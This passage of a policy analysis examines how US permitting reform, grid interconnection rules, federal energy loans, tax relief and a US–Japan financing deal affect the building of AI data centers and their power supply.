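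BAAJA covers far more than data centers. The table shows some of the changes that could affect them. The first four rows are based on Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), and the last is based on Edwards.

| Subject | Before | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a NEPA review | Up to six years | 150 days |
| What a court can do about a flawed review | Cancel the approval | Send the review back to the agency |
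| Who can sue | People whom the decision harms | Only those who commented during the review |
| Length of a nationwide water permit | Five years | Ten years |
| Grid upgrades for large data centers | Other customers may share the cost | Data centers pay |

The shorter deadline for lawsuits is the most widely reported change, but it may matter least. Bookbinder (2026), an environmental lawyer who opposes the law, concedes in the memo *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* that 150 days is plenty of time for anyone who took part in the review, and that opponents already try to sue quickly.

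The limit on courts goes further. Previously, a judge who found a serious flaw could cancel a permit and stop construction, but now the permit stays in force while the agency corrects its work. Bookbinder (2026), in *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, objects that agencies will have little reason to do careful reviews if a bad one can't stop a project. The change is valuable to builders because their lenders no longer have to worry that a NEPA lawsuit will halt a half-finished campus, pipeline or power line. How much this speeds up building is less certain, because the Supreme Court had already told judges in 2025 to defer more to agencies in NEPA cases.

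BAAJA also makes it much harder for a future administration to withdraw or tighten a permit. Supporters want to protect projects from political attack. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) notes that lawmakers probably had wind farms facing such attacks in mind, but that the protection covers all kinds of projects. The environmental law group warns that there is no exception for permits that an earlier administration granted illegally. For a data center on federal land, the protection could make a lease signed under Trump safer to borrow against. *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight* (Lavelle, 2026) reports that opponents worry about this.

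BAAJA will probably affect compute most through power, because it should make transmission lines, gas pipelines and power plants easier to build. Even Earthjustice calls parts of the grid reform very positive. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), a supportive account from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls the bill the most ambitious attempt to streamline infrastructure permitting in modern American history. But agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, and developers will then need years to build the lines, so the law can do little for data centers due to open before 2029.

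Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the permitting bill would help the AI industry. Evergreen Action denies that the bill is "pro data center" in the full title of *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026). In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) call it full of giveaways to AI companies and part of a White House effort to shield them from economic reality. Environmentalists quoted in Chow's *Congress's Permitting Bill Is a 'Massive Giveaway' to the AI Data Center* (2026) expect it to bring more gas-powered data centers.

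The prediction about gas is plausible, since some campuses already plan their own gas plants and the law makes pipelines easier to approve. "Bailout" is a poor description of the law's main provision on data centers, which requires federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, expects these data centers to contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under earlier policy.

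That is unlikely to slow construction much, because it works out to $5.5 billion a year, less than 1% of what the five hyperscalers are likely to spend on capital projects in 2026. It might even help them, since higher electricity bills are one of the main reasons people oppose data centers. A builder who can promise not to raise bills may find it easier to get the county board's approval.

The payment rule may be narrowed. On the day Trump signed the law, the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, that would exempt data centers used mainly for internet access, telecommunications and related services. Earthjustice's analysis is that the wording might cover cloud computing and AI services such as ChatGPT, although the group calls the effect uncertain (cited in Johnson, 2026, *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*). If regulators read it that broadly, many of the companies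 the rule was meant for could avoid paying. The House will probably vote on December 8, and the bill needs a two-thirds majority.

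## Connecting data centers to the grid

The new permitting law will take years to lead to new power lines. In the meantime, a data center campus that needs a gigawatt from the grid has to wait until the local utility can supply it. At many sites, this wait is longer than construction or any federal review, so it determines when the data center can open.

### How a large user gets power

A developer applies to the utility that owns the nearby high-voltage lines. The utility's engineers model the grid with the new demand added, including what happens if a line or power plant fails when demand is high. If equipment would overload, they list the upgrades needed, such as a substation, larger transformers or a new line. The developer then signs an agreement and pays a deposit, and the utility orders the equipment and starts building.

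In much of the country, a regional grid operator also checks the effect on the wider grid. The most important one for data centers is PJM, which runs the grid and the wholesale power market in all or part of 13 states and in Washington, D.C. Its territory includes northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centers. PJM has forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with data centers adding 30 GW of that, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)'s *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

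PJM has a queue for new power plants but none for large users. Instead, it relies on utilities to report the demand they expect (PJM, 2026). Developers often apply in several places for a single project, so these forecasts can be too high. After utilities lowered their forecasts in 2026, analysts said PJM's planned emergency purchase of new power supply could shrink from 6.8 GW to 0.63 GW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

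The developer normally pays for equipment that serves only its campus, but other customers help pay for shared lines. Under PJM's current rules, a utility can add the cost of local upgrades to the rates of everyone in its zone. For major regional lines, PJM divides half the cost among zones by their share of total demand and the other half by how much they use the line. Buckeye, a power supplier, told FERC that about 10 GW of demand growth in the Virginia utility Dominion's zone, largely from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. BAAJA directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay instead, but the regulators still have to write the rules.

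The IEA reports waits of up to five to ten years for a grid connection in many places. There doesn't seem to be a published average for how long large users wait in 2026.

Most of a long wait for a grid connection is spent on construction, because transformers are slow to arrive and a new high-voltage line also needs land and state approval. A faster federal review of the data center campus doesn't shorten any of these steps.

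### What federal regulators have decided

The energy secretary can propose rules to FERC, which regulates the interstate grid, but its commissioners decide. On October 23, 2025, Secretary Chris Wright directed them to consider national rules for connecting users larger than 20 megawatts. FERC then asked for comments on two of his main ideas. Under the first, utilities would finish connection studies within 60 days for users that agree to cut demand when the grid is short of power. Under the second, large users would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, but might get some of it back later.

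On June 18, 2026, FERC responded with separate orders to regional grid operators. It preliminarily found that PJM's rules appeared unjust because they don't clearly explain how PJM and its utilities will study large users. PJM had to defend the rules or propose better ones. FERC wanted studies within 60 to 90 days, a standard agreement for recovering upgrade costs, and a service for users willing to cut their demand. It suggested applying the rules to users of at least 50 megawatts.

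Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that this approach has produced workable rules before while limiting lawsuits. But the orders cover only regions with a grid operator of this kind, although FERC could still write rules for the others, according to another law firm, White & Case. Three of the seven Stargate sites are in Texas, which the orders don't cover because the state runs its own grid, mostly outside FERC's authority.

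*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that the orders fell short of what the administration wanted. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order didn't settle who pays for network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026).

PJM also tried to connect data centers before the region had enough power plants to serve them. Data centers that didn't bring new supply would have had to agree to be cut off first in a shortage. On October 9, FERC rejected most of this plan because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The decision left the issue largely to the states, which regulate retail power sales (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power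 To Data Centers*, 2026).

Five grid operators have proposed different reforms (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM wants to study large users and new power plants together in one year-long review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). This could avoid some new lines where a plant is close to a data center. But Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, says it would slow down both data centers and power plants. The review would take at least four times as long as FERC had in mind for studying a large user, although it would cover more.

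More than a year after Wright's proposal, PJM still has no faster route for an ordinary data center. Faster studies would have a limited effect. If a utility finishes a study in three months instead of a year, it can order equipment nine months sooner, but the campus still can't connect until the utility finishes building.

### Waiting for firm power or accepting cuts

A data center with a firm connection can draw its full power at any time, so the utility must first finish every upgrade needed for the busiest hours of the year. A data center with an interruptible connection can start earlier by using spare capacity, but it must cut its demand when the grid is full.

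In this example, a one-gigawatt campus takes 30 months to build, and the grid upgrades take 60. The line to the site is ready when the buildings are. Until the upgrades are finished, the interruptible site has to switch off for 100 hours a year.

| | Waits for firm power | Accepts cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings finished | Month 30 | Month 30 |
| Data center opens | Month 60 | Month 30 |
| Time switched off before month 60 | Not yet open | About 4 days a year |
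| Computing by month 60 | None | About 2.5 gigawatt-years |

The cuts cost much less than waiting for power. Based on Epoch AI's cost figures, 100 idle hours waste about $90 million, while a finished campus that waits a month for power wastes over $650 million. Even if the site had to switch off for 1,000 hours a year, it would still provide about 2.2 gigawatt-years of computing before the other site opened. The company could also run its own generators during the cuts, but air permits may limit how long it can use diesel engines.

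The advantage disappears if the site can't draw any power until the utility builds a new line or substation. Some tenants may also refuse interruptions, because they run services that customers use at all hours.

Few places offer this choice yet. On June 5, 2026, FERC approved an interruptible service from the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains. Data centers there can use it for up to seven years while they arrange firm power.

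In PJM, FERC has ordered a similar interim service for data centers that share a grid connection with a power plant. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* predicts that this service will get data centers onto the grid sooner, since they would otherwise probably have to wait for all the upgrades. However, an existing power plant can't divert its capacity from the grid to a data center until the necessary upgrades are in service, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

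### Emergency orders and upgraded lines

The Energy Department can order power plants to run during an emergency. In May 2025, just before the Campbell coal plant in Michigan and two units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania were due to close, it ordered them to stay open. Each order lasts up to 90 days, but the department can renew it. The orders preserve supply that new data centers might otherwise have to replace, but they don't add any of the power lines needed to connect those data centers to the grid.

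Before Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, Wright also told grid operators that they could use data centers' backup generators as a last resort to prevent blackouts. Several operators asked for emergency orders and received them, according to the Department of Energy. If operators could count on these generators every year, they might be able to connect more data centers before finishing upgrades.

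But the switch has to be coordinated, because a sudden drop in demand can upset the grid's voltage and frequency. On July 22, 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data centers in PJM unexpectedly switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on the grid. PJM (2026) called it the largest such event in its history. To prevent such drops, PJM has asked FERC to approve rules that would keep data centers connected during disturbances.

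The department's $1.9 billion SPARK program supports power line projects such as reconductoring, which means replacing the wires on existing towers with ones that carry more power. This can be much faster than building a new line because the utility already has the route. But the program is small for a national one. Its budget is less than a sixth of the $12 billion of transmission investment that Buckeye linked to growth in Dominion's zone.

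### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

At a White House event on March 4, 2026, seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge: OpenAI, xAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon. As the Department of Energy summarizes it, technology companies promise to:

- build, bring or buy new power supplies to meet their needs
- pay for all the new power delivery equipment they require
- negotiate separate electricity rates
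- invest in local jobs and training
- work with grid operators to make the grid more reliable

In July, 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 data center developers also signed the pledge on data center power prices, according to MeriTalk. *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026) reported that most Republican governors were signing, while Democratic governors said the White House hadn't contacted them.

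The pledge is not binding. POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* describes it as non-regulatory, and energy experts cited by Guillén question whether it will do much to protect consumers. Its terms become enforceable only if utilities put them into contracts or regulators put them into rules, as BAAJA now requires for some of the costs.

A data center required to bring new power loses no time if it can connect now and pay for a plant that opens later. If the plant has to be running first, the company may wait about five years for a gas turbine. PJM's independent market monitor wanted a strict version of this second approach, in which large users would wait in a queue until the region had enough power plants and lines for them. FERC denied the monitor's complaint, RTO Insider reported.

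The pledge sets no such order, so it probably delays few projects. In some places, bringing a power plant can even save time. The Southwest Power Pool has a separate, faster study process for plants that serve only a large user nearby, and in June 2026 FERC approved a temporary fast track for new power plants in PJM.

### What has happened to power prices in PJM

PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay for this and pass the cost on to their customers. The price rose more than elevenfold in four auctions.

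| Year of supply, from June | Price per megawatt per day in most of PJM | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $29 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025–26 | $270 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026–27 | $329 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027–28 | $333 | $16.4 billion |

The last two prices hit a temporary cap. PJM calculated that the 2027–28 price would have been about $530 without it. Even at the capped price, PJM bought 6.6 GW less than its reliability standard required, according to FERC (2026). In April 2026, FERC extended the price limits to the next two auctions.

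The market monitor estimated the effect of data centers by recalculating the auctions without their current and forecast demand. It attributed to them $9.3 billion (63%) of the 2025–26 cost, and about $23 billion of the $47 billion total for the three most expensive auctions in the table. Some of the forecast demand was for data centers that didn't exist yet, and customers will have paid for power plants to serve them even if they never open.

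PJM attributed the first jump to growing demand, but also to plant closures and to new rules that gave many of the remaining plants credit for less capacity. This is compatible with the monitor's explanation, because when supply is tight, a small change in either supply or demand can move the price a lot. Fewer closures or fewer data centers could each have prevented much of the same increase. The monitor's figures are therefore good evidence that data centers raised prices substantially, but they don't show that data centers were the only cause of that part of the increase.

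These prices hardly discourage builders. At the 2027–28 price, a gigawatt campus would pay about $120 million a year for capacity, about 1.4% of what its computers cost to own and run. Households notice the increase much more, and their anger over bills can keep a developer from getting the local approval it needs.

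## Loans, loan guarantees and tax relief

Anger over electricity bills is also one reason the federal government now lends so much to utilities. On February 25, 2026, the Energy Department closed the largest loan in its history, a $26.5 billion package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, two subsidiaries of Southern Company. The utilities are spending heavily on power plants and lines, largely because of data centers, and cheaper borrowing lets them charge customers less for the work.

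### How federal credit lowers the price of money

A lender charges interest partly to cover the chance that the borrower won't repay. If the government promises to repay the loan if the borrower doesn't, the lender takes almost no risk and can charge little more than the government pays to borrow.

The Energy Department guarantees Southern's loan, which comes from the Treasury, according to Latitude Media. The government is therefore both lender and guarantor, which is the department's usual arrangement. Under its *Program Guidance for the Title 17 Energy Financing Program* (2026), the borrower pays the Treasury's own interest rate for a loan of the same length, plus 0.375 percentage points and a charge that rises with the risk. The department can also guarantee up to 90% of a bank loan, which leaves the bank with some of its own money at stake and so a reason to check the borrower.

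The department expects Southern to save more than $300 million a year in interest once it has drawn the whole $26.5 billion, which implies a rate about 1.1 percentage points lower. On the standard schedule, fees for the two utilities would total about $37 million, or less than two months of those savings. Southern Company (2026) estimates that customers will gain $7 billion over the roughly 30 years of the loans, or about $230 million a year on average. An average below $300 million is plausible because the savings start small and shrink again as the company repays.

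A similar discount would be worth less to a data center than an earlier power connection. If the government lent 80% of the cost of a $41 billion, one-gigawatt campus at 1.1 percentage points below the market rate, the owner would save about $360 million a year. A finished campus wastes that much in two and a half weeks of waiting for power. An AI company with weak credit would save more than a utility because private lenders charge it higher interest, but the department's risk charge would offset part of the extra savings.

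### What a loan costs the government

A loan that the borrower repays in full costs taxpayers little, so Congress doesn't budget for the whole amount. Since 1990, federal law has required agencies to estimate each loan's lifetime cost, known as the credit subsidy cost. This is the present value of what the government expects to pay out, minus the present value of what it expects to get back, excluding administrative costs.

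For a loan repaid in one payment after a year, the formula is:

**Cost = L − L × (1 + i) × (1 − p × g) ÷ (1 + d) − F**

L is the amount lent, i is the interest rate, and F is the fee that the borrower pays at the start. p is the probability of default, and g is the loss given default, the share of the debt that the government fails to recover. d is the government's own borrowing rate, which converts next year's money into today's.

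Suppose the government lends $1 billion for one year when the Treasury borrows at 4%. The borrower pays 4.375% interest and a $6 million fee. If the borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting, and the government would lose 40% of the debt in a default, the government can expect to lose 4% of the $1,043.75 million it is owed. That leaves $1,002 million, which is worth $963.5 million today at the Treasury's 4% rate. Subtracting this and the fee from $1 billion gives a cost to the government of $30.5 million. The table compares this borrower with two others on the same terms.

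| Borrower (invented examples) | Chance of default | Loss given default | Credit subsidy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utility | 1% | 40% | −$5.6 million |
| New power developer | 10% | 40% | $30.5 million |
| First factory of its kind | 20% | 60% | $110.8 million |

A real loan can run for 30 years, so the department repeats the calculation for every payment. According to the department's page *Credit Subsidy*, the department itself estimates the chance of default and the recovery rate, then enters them into a model that the White House budget office has approved.

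A negative cost means the government expects to make money. With a budget of $100 million for credit subsidies, it could lend about $3.3 billion to developers like the one in the table but only $0.9 billion to such factories. Loans to the utility would use none of the budget. A department that wants to lend a lot quickly therefore has good reason to choose safe borrowers. In the main program, the borrower has to pay the subsidy cost if Congress hasn't provided enough money for it. This is hardest for the risky projects that have the most trouble getting a bank loan.

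The formula also counts only the losses the government expects on average. Private lenders charge extra because losses tend to cluster in bad times. Some of Southern's savings come from taxpayers taking that risk without charging for it.

### The Energy Dominance Financing program

The department's authority comes from Title XVII of the Energy Policy Act of 2005. In 2022, under President Biden, Congress added section 1706, which let the department guarantee up to $250 billion of loans to reuse old energy sites or cut pollution at working ones. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025, rewrote that section. The department renamed the program Energy Dominance Financing and implemented the changes that October in a rule, *Energy Dominance Financing Amendments* (2025).

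The biggest change is a new category of projects that supply electricity when the grid needs it. These can be on new sites, so a utility can now borrow to build a gas plant on empty land. Congress also dropped the requirement to reduce emissions and extended the deadline by two years, to September 30, 2028. A utility that borrows must still pass the financial benefit on to its customers or the communities it serves.

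The department can finance up to 80% of a project's cost, though 40 to 60% is more common. It often takes up to a year to go from a formal application to a conditional commitment. At that point, the department has approved the terms, but the borrower gets no money until it meets the remaining conditions and both sides sign the final contracts. A project generally can't combine one of these loans with a federal grant or another federal loan, but it can use tax credits.

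In July 2026, the lending office had more than $289 billion of available authority across all its programs, according to Power Magazine's *World’s Largest Energy Lender Steers Federal Financing Toward Baseload, Transmission, and Nuclear*. The amount left in Energy Dominance Financing matters more for power plants. EFI Foundation's *The Clock Is Ticking on DOE’s Loan Authority* (2026), an analysis by an energy think tank, put it at $147 billion in October, after the Biden administration had used $47 billion of the $250 billion and the Trump administration $56 billion.

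To use the rest by the deadline, the office would have to commit about $6.4 billion a month, more than twice its average since January 2025. A few more packages as large as Southern's would use most of that money. Lending the same total to small developers would take dozens of loans and far more work.

### Which deals have closed, and when they could deliver power

The table lists the main loans for electricity and gas supply. Most of the amounts come from Power Magazine and the department's own summary, *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026).

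| Borrower or project | Loan | Status | What it pays for | When it could deliver power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Company, Georgia and Alabama | Up to $26.5 billion | Closed February 2026 | Gas, nuclear, hydropower, batteries and power lines | In stages over several years |
| Alliant Energy, Iowa and Wisconsin | $5.1 billion | Closed October 2026 | 2.6 GW of new or upgraded plants and storage | No date in the loan announcement |
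| AEP Texas | Up to $3.26 billion | Closed July 2026 | About 100 power line projects | Adds no power plants |
| American Electric Power (AEP), five other states | $1.6 billion | Closed October 2025 | About 5,000 miles of upgraded lines | Adds no power plants |
| DTE Gas, Michigan | $1.6 billion | Closed June 2026 | About 800 miles of gas pipes | Adds no power plants |
| Crane reactor, Pennsylvania | $1 billion | Closed November 2025 | Restart of 0.8 GW | 2027, the owner's target when the loan closed |
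| Palisades reactor, Michigan | Up to $1.52 billion | Closed 2024, under Biden | Restart of 0.8 GW | Restart not complete in July 2026 |
| Ten new reactors | $17.5 billion | Conditional, June 2026 | Parts for 11 GW | Mid-2030s |
| Wyoming Intertie | Up to $2.8 billion | Conditional, November 2026 | Power line that can carry 1.8 GW | Adds no power plants |

The closed loans from Trump's second term in this table total about $39 billion, and the conditional ones about $20 billion. The EFI Foundation's figure of $56 billion probably includes conditional loans, since the closed loans listed here totaled only $34 billion when the foundation published its analysis.

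The list isn't complete. *Energy Department Closes $5.1 Billion Loan to Lower Electricity Costs* (2026) describes the Alliant loan as the tenth closed under Trump. The day before that announcement, the department had announced a $5 billion nuclear loan covering Illinois, Maryland and Pennsylvania. The program also lends for purposes other than electricity, including a $480 million loan for offshore oil and gas that closed in November.

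The largest conditional loan would help up to five pairs of owners buy the reactor parts that take longest to make, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Each pair would be the reactor maker Westinghouse and a utility or energy company, and would have to put in $1 billion before drawing any federal money. ABC News' *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (2026) reported that the money doesn't cover construction. Officials hope that all ten reactors will be under construction by 2030, so the loan won't help data centers this decade.

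The department estimates that ordering the parts early and in bulk could bring the reactors forward by up to three years. This is a sensible use of public credit, because manufacturers won't expand their factories for one uncertain order, and utilities are unwilling to order parts years before they have approval to build. But the estimate assumes that the owners can raise the money for construction. The last two large reactors built from scratch in the United States, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, use the same design and were finished years late and billions of dollars over budget.

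### How much power the loans add

The department's project page, *Southern Company*, lists 16.7 GW of capacity that Southern will build or upgrade, much more than all seven Stargate sites would need. Much of that capacity already exists. About 6 GW is nuclear capacity from license renewals and upgrades, and a renewal keeps an existing reactor running without adding to its output. The clearest addition is 5 GW of new gas plants.

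Southern would probably have built most of these anyway. Its spending plan for 2025 to 2029 is $81 billion, and the loan equals almost a third of that (Denning, 2026, *This $26.5 Billion Power Loan Is About Elections*). A former loan official told Latitude Media that the program lowers interest costs across the whole company, so "it doesn't really matter what it funds." Southern could also have borrowed the money at market rates. Under the department's guidance, the program is for projects that struggle to get adequate private loans on competitive terms, which is hard to reconcile with a loan to one of the country's biggest utilities.

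The history of the deal supports the same conclusion. According to the same official, Southern originally applied under Biden for about $20 billion, mostly for power lines, with some for solar. After the 2024 election, it asked the department to pause the loan. The new version dropped the solar and added the gas plants. Southern was able to wait more than a year for the money, so its most urgent projects can't have depended on the loan.

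The loan could still help data centers by making regulators more willing to approve construction. Possible projects from large users in Southern's region would need 75 GW. Regulators have frozen rates through 2027 in Alabama and through 2028 in Georgia, and savings of $300 million a year make it easier to keep bills down when the freezes end. The effect is small, though, because the savings are less than 2% of what Southern plans to spend in an average year.

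The two reactor restarts are more likely to have depended on federal credit, Palisades more so than Crane. The energy company Constellation announced the Crane restart in September 2024, along with a 20-year contract to sell the power to Microsoft. The federal loan closed 14 months later, so it mostly lowered the cost of a project that already had a buyer for its power. Palisades had shut down in 2022, and its owner, Holtec, had bought it to dismantle it. Holtec would probably have done so without public money for a restart.

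These gains have to be weighed against the department's cancellations. It reviewed $104 billion of Biden-era loans and commitments, and by July 2026 it had canceled or was canceling almost $30 billion and revising another $53 billion. The canceled commitments included a guarantee of nearly $5 billion for the Grain Belt Express, a power line that would have carried 5 GW from Kansas to more populated parts of the Midwest. Its capacity would have been almost three times that of the Wyoming line the department now wants to finance. *Energy Department Announces $2.8 Billion Loan to Strengthen Grid Reliability* (2026) justifies the Wyoming loan partly by the need to move more electricity to where demand is growing, which was also a reason to build Grain Belt. In February, Latitude Media reported that federal courts were considering whether the cancellations were legal.

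### Loans to data centers themselves

None of these loans went to a data center, and the department's online list of loan announcements doesn't include one either. The program's rules make such a loan difficult because a data center mainly uses electricity. A project has to produce, move or store energy, make equipment or minerals for doing so, or fit another category, such as more efficient use of energy. The department's list of example projects includes reactors, pipelines, mines and factories for grid parts, but no data centers.

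A power plant beside a data center campus has a better chance of qualifying, especially if it also sells power to the grid, because the department prefers projects with a strong and direct link to grid reliability. A gas plant that serves only one data center may not qualify.

In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to arrange financial support that could go directly to data centers, but it is unclear whether the department has done so. The support would matter most to AI developers with weak credit, but a November 2025 dispute over a possible federal "backstop" for OpenAI made such help politically awkward.

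For now, federal credit reaches data centers through the companies that sell them power. This also protects the government, because if an AI company fails and leaves a utility with too many power plants, regulators will usually let the utility recover at least part of the cost from its other customers. Households that benefit from the lower interest rate therefore also bear some of the loan's risk. In one example in its guidance, the department treats a regulator's approval to charge customers as enough to show that a utility can repay.

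### Solyndra, Tesla and Vogtle

The program's best-known failure is Solyndra, a California maker of solar panels. It received a $535 million loan guarantee in 2009. It went bankrupt in 2011, after the price of ordinary panels collapsed, and taxpayers lost nearly all the money.

Tesla borrowed $465 million from a related program for vehicle makers in 2010, when it had sold only about a thousand cars. The loan helped pay for its first large factory, and Tesla repaid it in 2013, nine years early. The government had taken much of the risk but earned only interest on what became an extremely successful investment. Lenders generally lose money when a project fails but don't share in the profits when it succeeds.

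Georgia Power and its partners borrowed about $12 billion for the Vogtle reactors, $8.3 billion of it under Obama and the rest in Trump's first term. The loans helped keep the project going through delays and cost overruns, but they couldn't make construction fast. Both reactors now run.

Losses across all the department's loans since 2005 have been around 2%, which the EFI Foundation notes is comparable to what commercial banks lose on much less risky lending. The department has therefore judged its borrowers well overall, and Solyndra was an exception.

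A low loss rate doesn't show that the loans made a difference. The department could keep losses near zero by lending only to large utilities, most of which would have found the money elsewhere. Early loans to Tesla and the first large solar farms were much riskier, but they probably made more difference because private lenders had little experience with such projects. Recent lending is moving toward safer borrowers. The Southern package is almost 50 times the size of the Solyndra guarantee, and it went to a company with a century of experience building power plants.

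### Writing off computers immediately

Tax relief can involve sums as large as loans do, but it gets less attention because a company claims it on its tax return, and no official has to approve a project or announce a deal.

A company that buys equipment can deduct the price from its taxable profit. Normally, it has to spread the deduction for computers over six tax years. The 2025 tax law permanently lets companies deduct the full price in the first year for equipment they acquired after January 19, 2025. The total deduction stays the same, but the company gets it sooner.

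Computers and networking for a one-gigawatt campus cost about $28 billion. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, deducting that amount saves $5.88 billion in tax. The table shows when the company gets these savings, with present values based on an 8% return.

| Tax year | Normal schedule | Immediate write-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.18 billion | $5.88 billion |
| 2 | $1.88 billion | 0 |
| 3 | $1.13 billion | 0 |
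| 4 | $0.68 billion | 0 |
| 5 | $0.68 billion | 0 |
| 6 | $0.34 billion | 0 |
| Present value | $5.15 billion | $5.88 billion |

The immediate write-off is therefore worth about $0.73 billion, or 2.6% of the price of the computers. The 2025 law accounts for most but not all of this, because the old rules would still have let companies write off 20% immediately in 2026.

The effect on cash is much larger. In the first year, the company pays $4.7 billion less tax than it would on the normal schedule, and it pays the difference back over the next five years. This works like an interest-free loan from the government, but the company doesn't have to apply for it or wait a year for approval. The timing helps the hyperscalers, whose capital spending was on course to exceed their cash from operations in 2026.

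The write-off most helps the companies that are least short of money, because a company needs taxable profits to benefit right away. Microsoft or Alphabet can use the whole deduction, while an AI developer that loses money can only carry it forward to later years. If that developer rents computing from a profitable cloud company, the cloud company gets the deduction and may pass some of the saving on through a lower price.

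### State sales-tax exemptions

States usually tax equipment purchases, but many exempt data centers. At a 6% tax rate, the exemption saves $1.7 billion on $28 billion of computers. That is more than twice the value of the federal write-off, and the owner saves again each time it replaces the chips.

Tax exemptions can quickly become expensive for states. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that the state's data center exemption cost $928 million in fiscal 2023, before the largest AI campuses were built. Most states don't cap the total, so the cost grows with the number and price of the chips companies install. States also get few permanent jobs in return, because a finished data center needs only a small staff.

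An exemption can easily determine which state gets a campus. At least 37 states offer tax breaks for data centers, so if one state charged the full tax, adding about 4% to a campus's total cost, a developer with several suitable sites could go elsewhere. Exemptions have less effect on how much gets built nationally. If every state charged a 6% tax, some projects with thin margins might not go ahead, but most developers would still build where they could get power. When memory chips are scarce, tax relief can't increase the number on the market, and some of the savings may go toward higher bids for them.

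### OpenAI's request for a 35% tax credit

A tax credit is worth much more than a deduction of the same size because it comes directly off the tax bill. Companies that build chip factories in the United States can claim 35% of the cost through the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, up from 25% before the 2025 tax law. A company that owes too little tax to use the full credit can receive the rest as a payment.

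In a letter on October 27, 2025, OpenAI asked the White House science office to work with Congress on extending this credit to AI data centers. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, argued that the extension would lower the cost of capital and draw in private money. He also wanted the credit to cover AI servers, suppliers to chip factories, and grid equipment such as transformers and the special steel used in them.

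The next table compares the value of this credit with that of other kinds of help for the same $41 billion campus, assuming the credit covers the whole cost.

| Help | Value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Power one month sooner for a finished campus | $0.65 billion |
| Federal loan for 80% of the cost, at 1.1 points below market | $0.36 billion a year |
| Immediate write-off of the computers | $0.73 billion, once |
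| Exemption from a 6% sales tax on the computers | $1.7 billion per purchase |
| 35% tax credit, as OpenAI requested | $14 billion, once |

A credit of $14 billion could make an otherwise unprofitable campus profitable, and it would help a company like OpenAI, which has less taxable profit and weaker credit than its competitors. But companies would also claim it for campuses they already plan to build. The seven Stargate sites are estimated to cost $360 billion in total, so if all of them qualified, the credit would cost the Treasury about $126 billion.

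The part of the request about grid equipment is easier to justify, because one transformer factory can supply many campuses. Lehane argued that direct federal funding, such as grants and loans, could cut the wait for critical grid parts from years to months. That is optimistic, since new factories take time to build and staff.

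## Japanese money, federal land and the Ohio campus leased by OpenAI

Federal loans and tax credits put American taxpayers' money at stake, but the Trump administration has also used the threat of tariffs to get Japan to pay for power plants and factories in the United States. The main AI project to benefit is a planned campus near Piketon, Ohio, where OpenAI has leased about 8 GW. The campus also involves federal land, fast-tracked permits and new power lines, so it is a good test of what these tools achieve together.

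### How the US–Japan agreement works

In July 2025, Japan agreed to finance $550 billion of projects in the United States. In return, Trump set tariffs on most Japanese goods at 15% instead of the 25% he had threatened. The two governments signed a memorandum setting out the terms on September 4. It covers industries such as energy, chips, minerals, shipbuilding and AI, and its deadline is January 19, 2029, the last full day of Trump's term.

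President Trump chooses the projects. A committee under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recommends them to him after consulting a second committee, which includes Japanese members. Once he has chosen a project, Japan has at least 45 business days to provide the money.

Japan can refuse, but Trump may then raise tariffs on Japanese goods. This threat weakened in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law. His tariffs on cars, one of Japan's biggest exports to the United States, rest on a different law, so a refusal could still be expensive.

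The US government sets up and controls a separate company for each project. Most of the Japanese money comes from or through two state institutions. The Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) lends directly, and Nippon Export and Investment Insurance (NEXI) insures loans from commercial banks, which makes the banks willing to lend more. Japan's chief negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, said in July 2025 that he expected only 1 or 2% of the total to go toward ownership stakes. The $550 billion is therefore mostly a limit on loans and insurance, and an insured loan costs the Japanese government nothing unless the borrower fails to pay.

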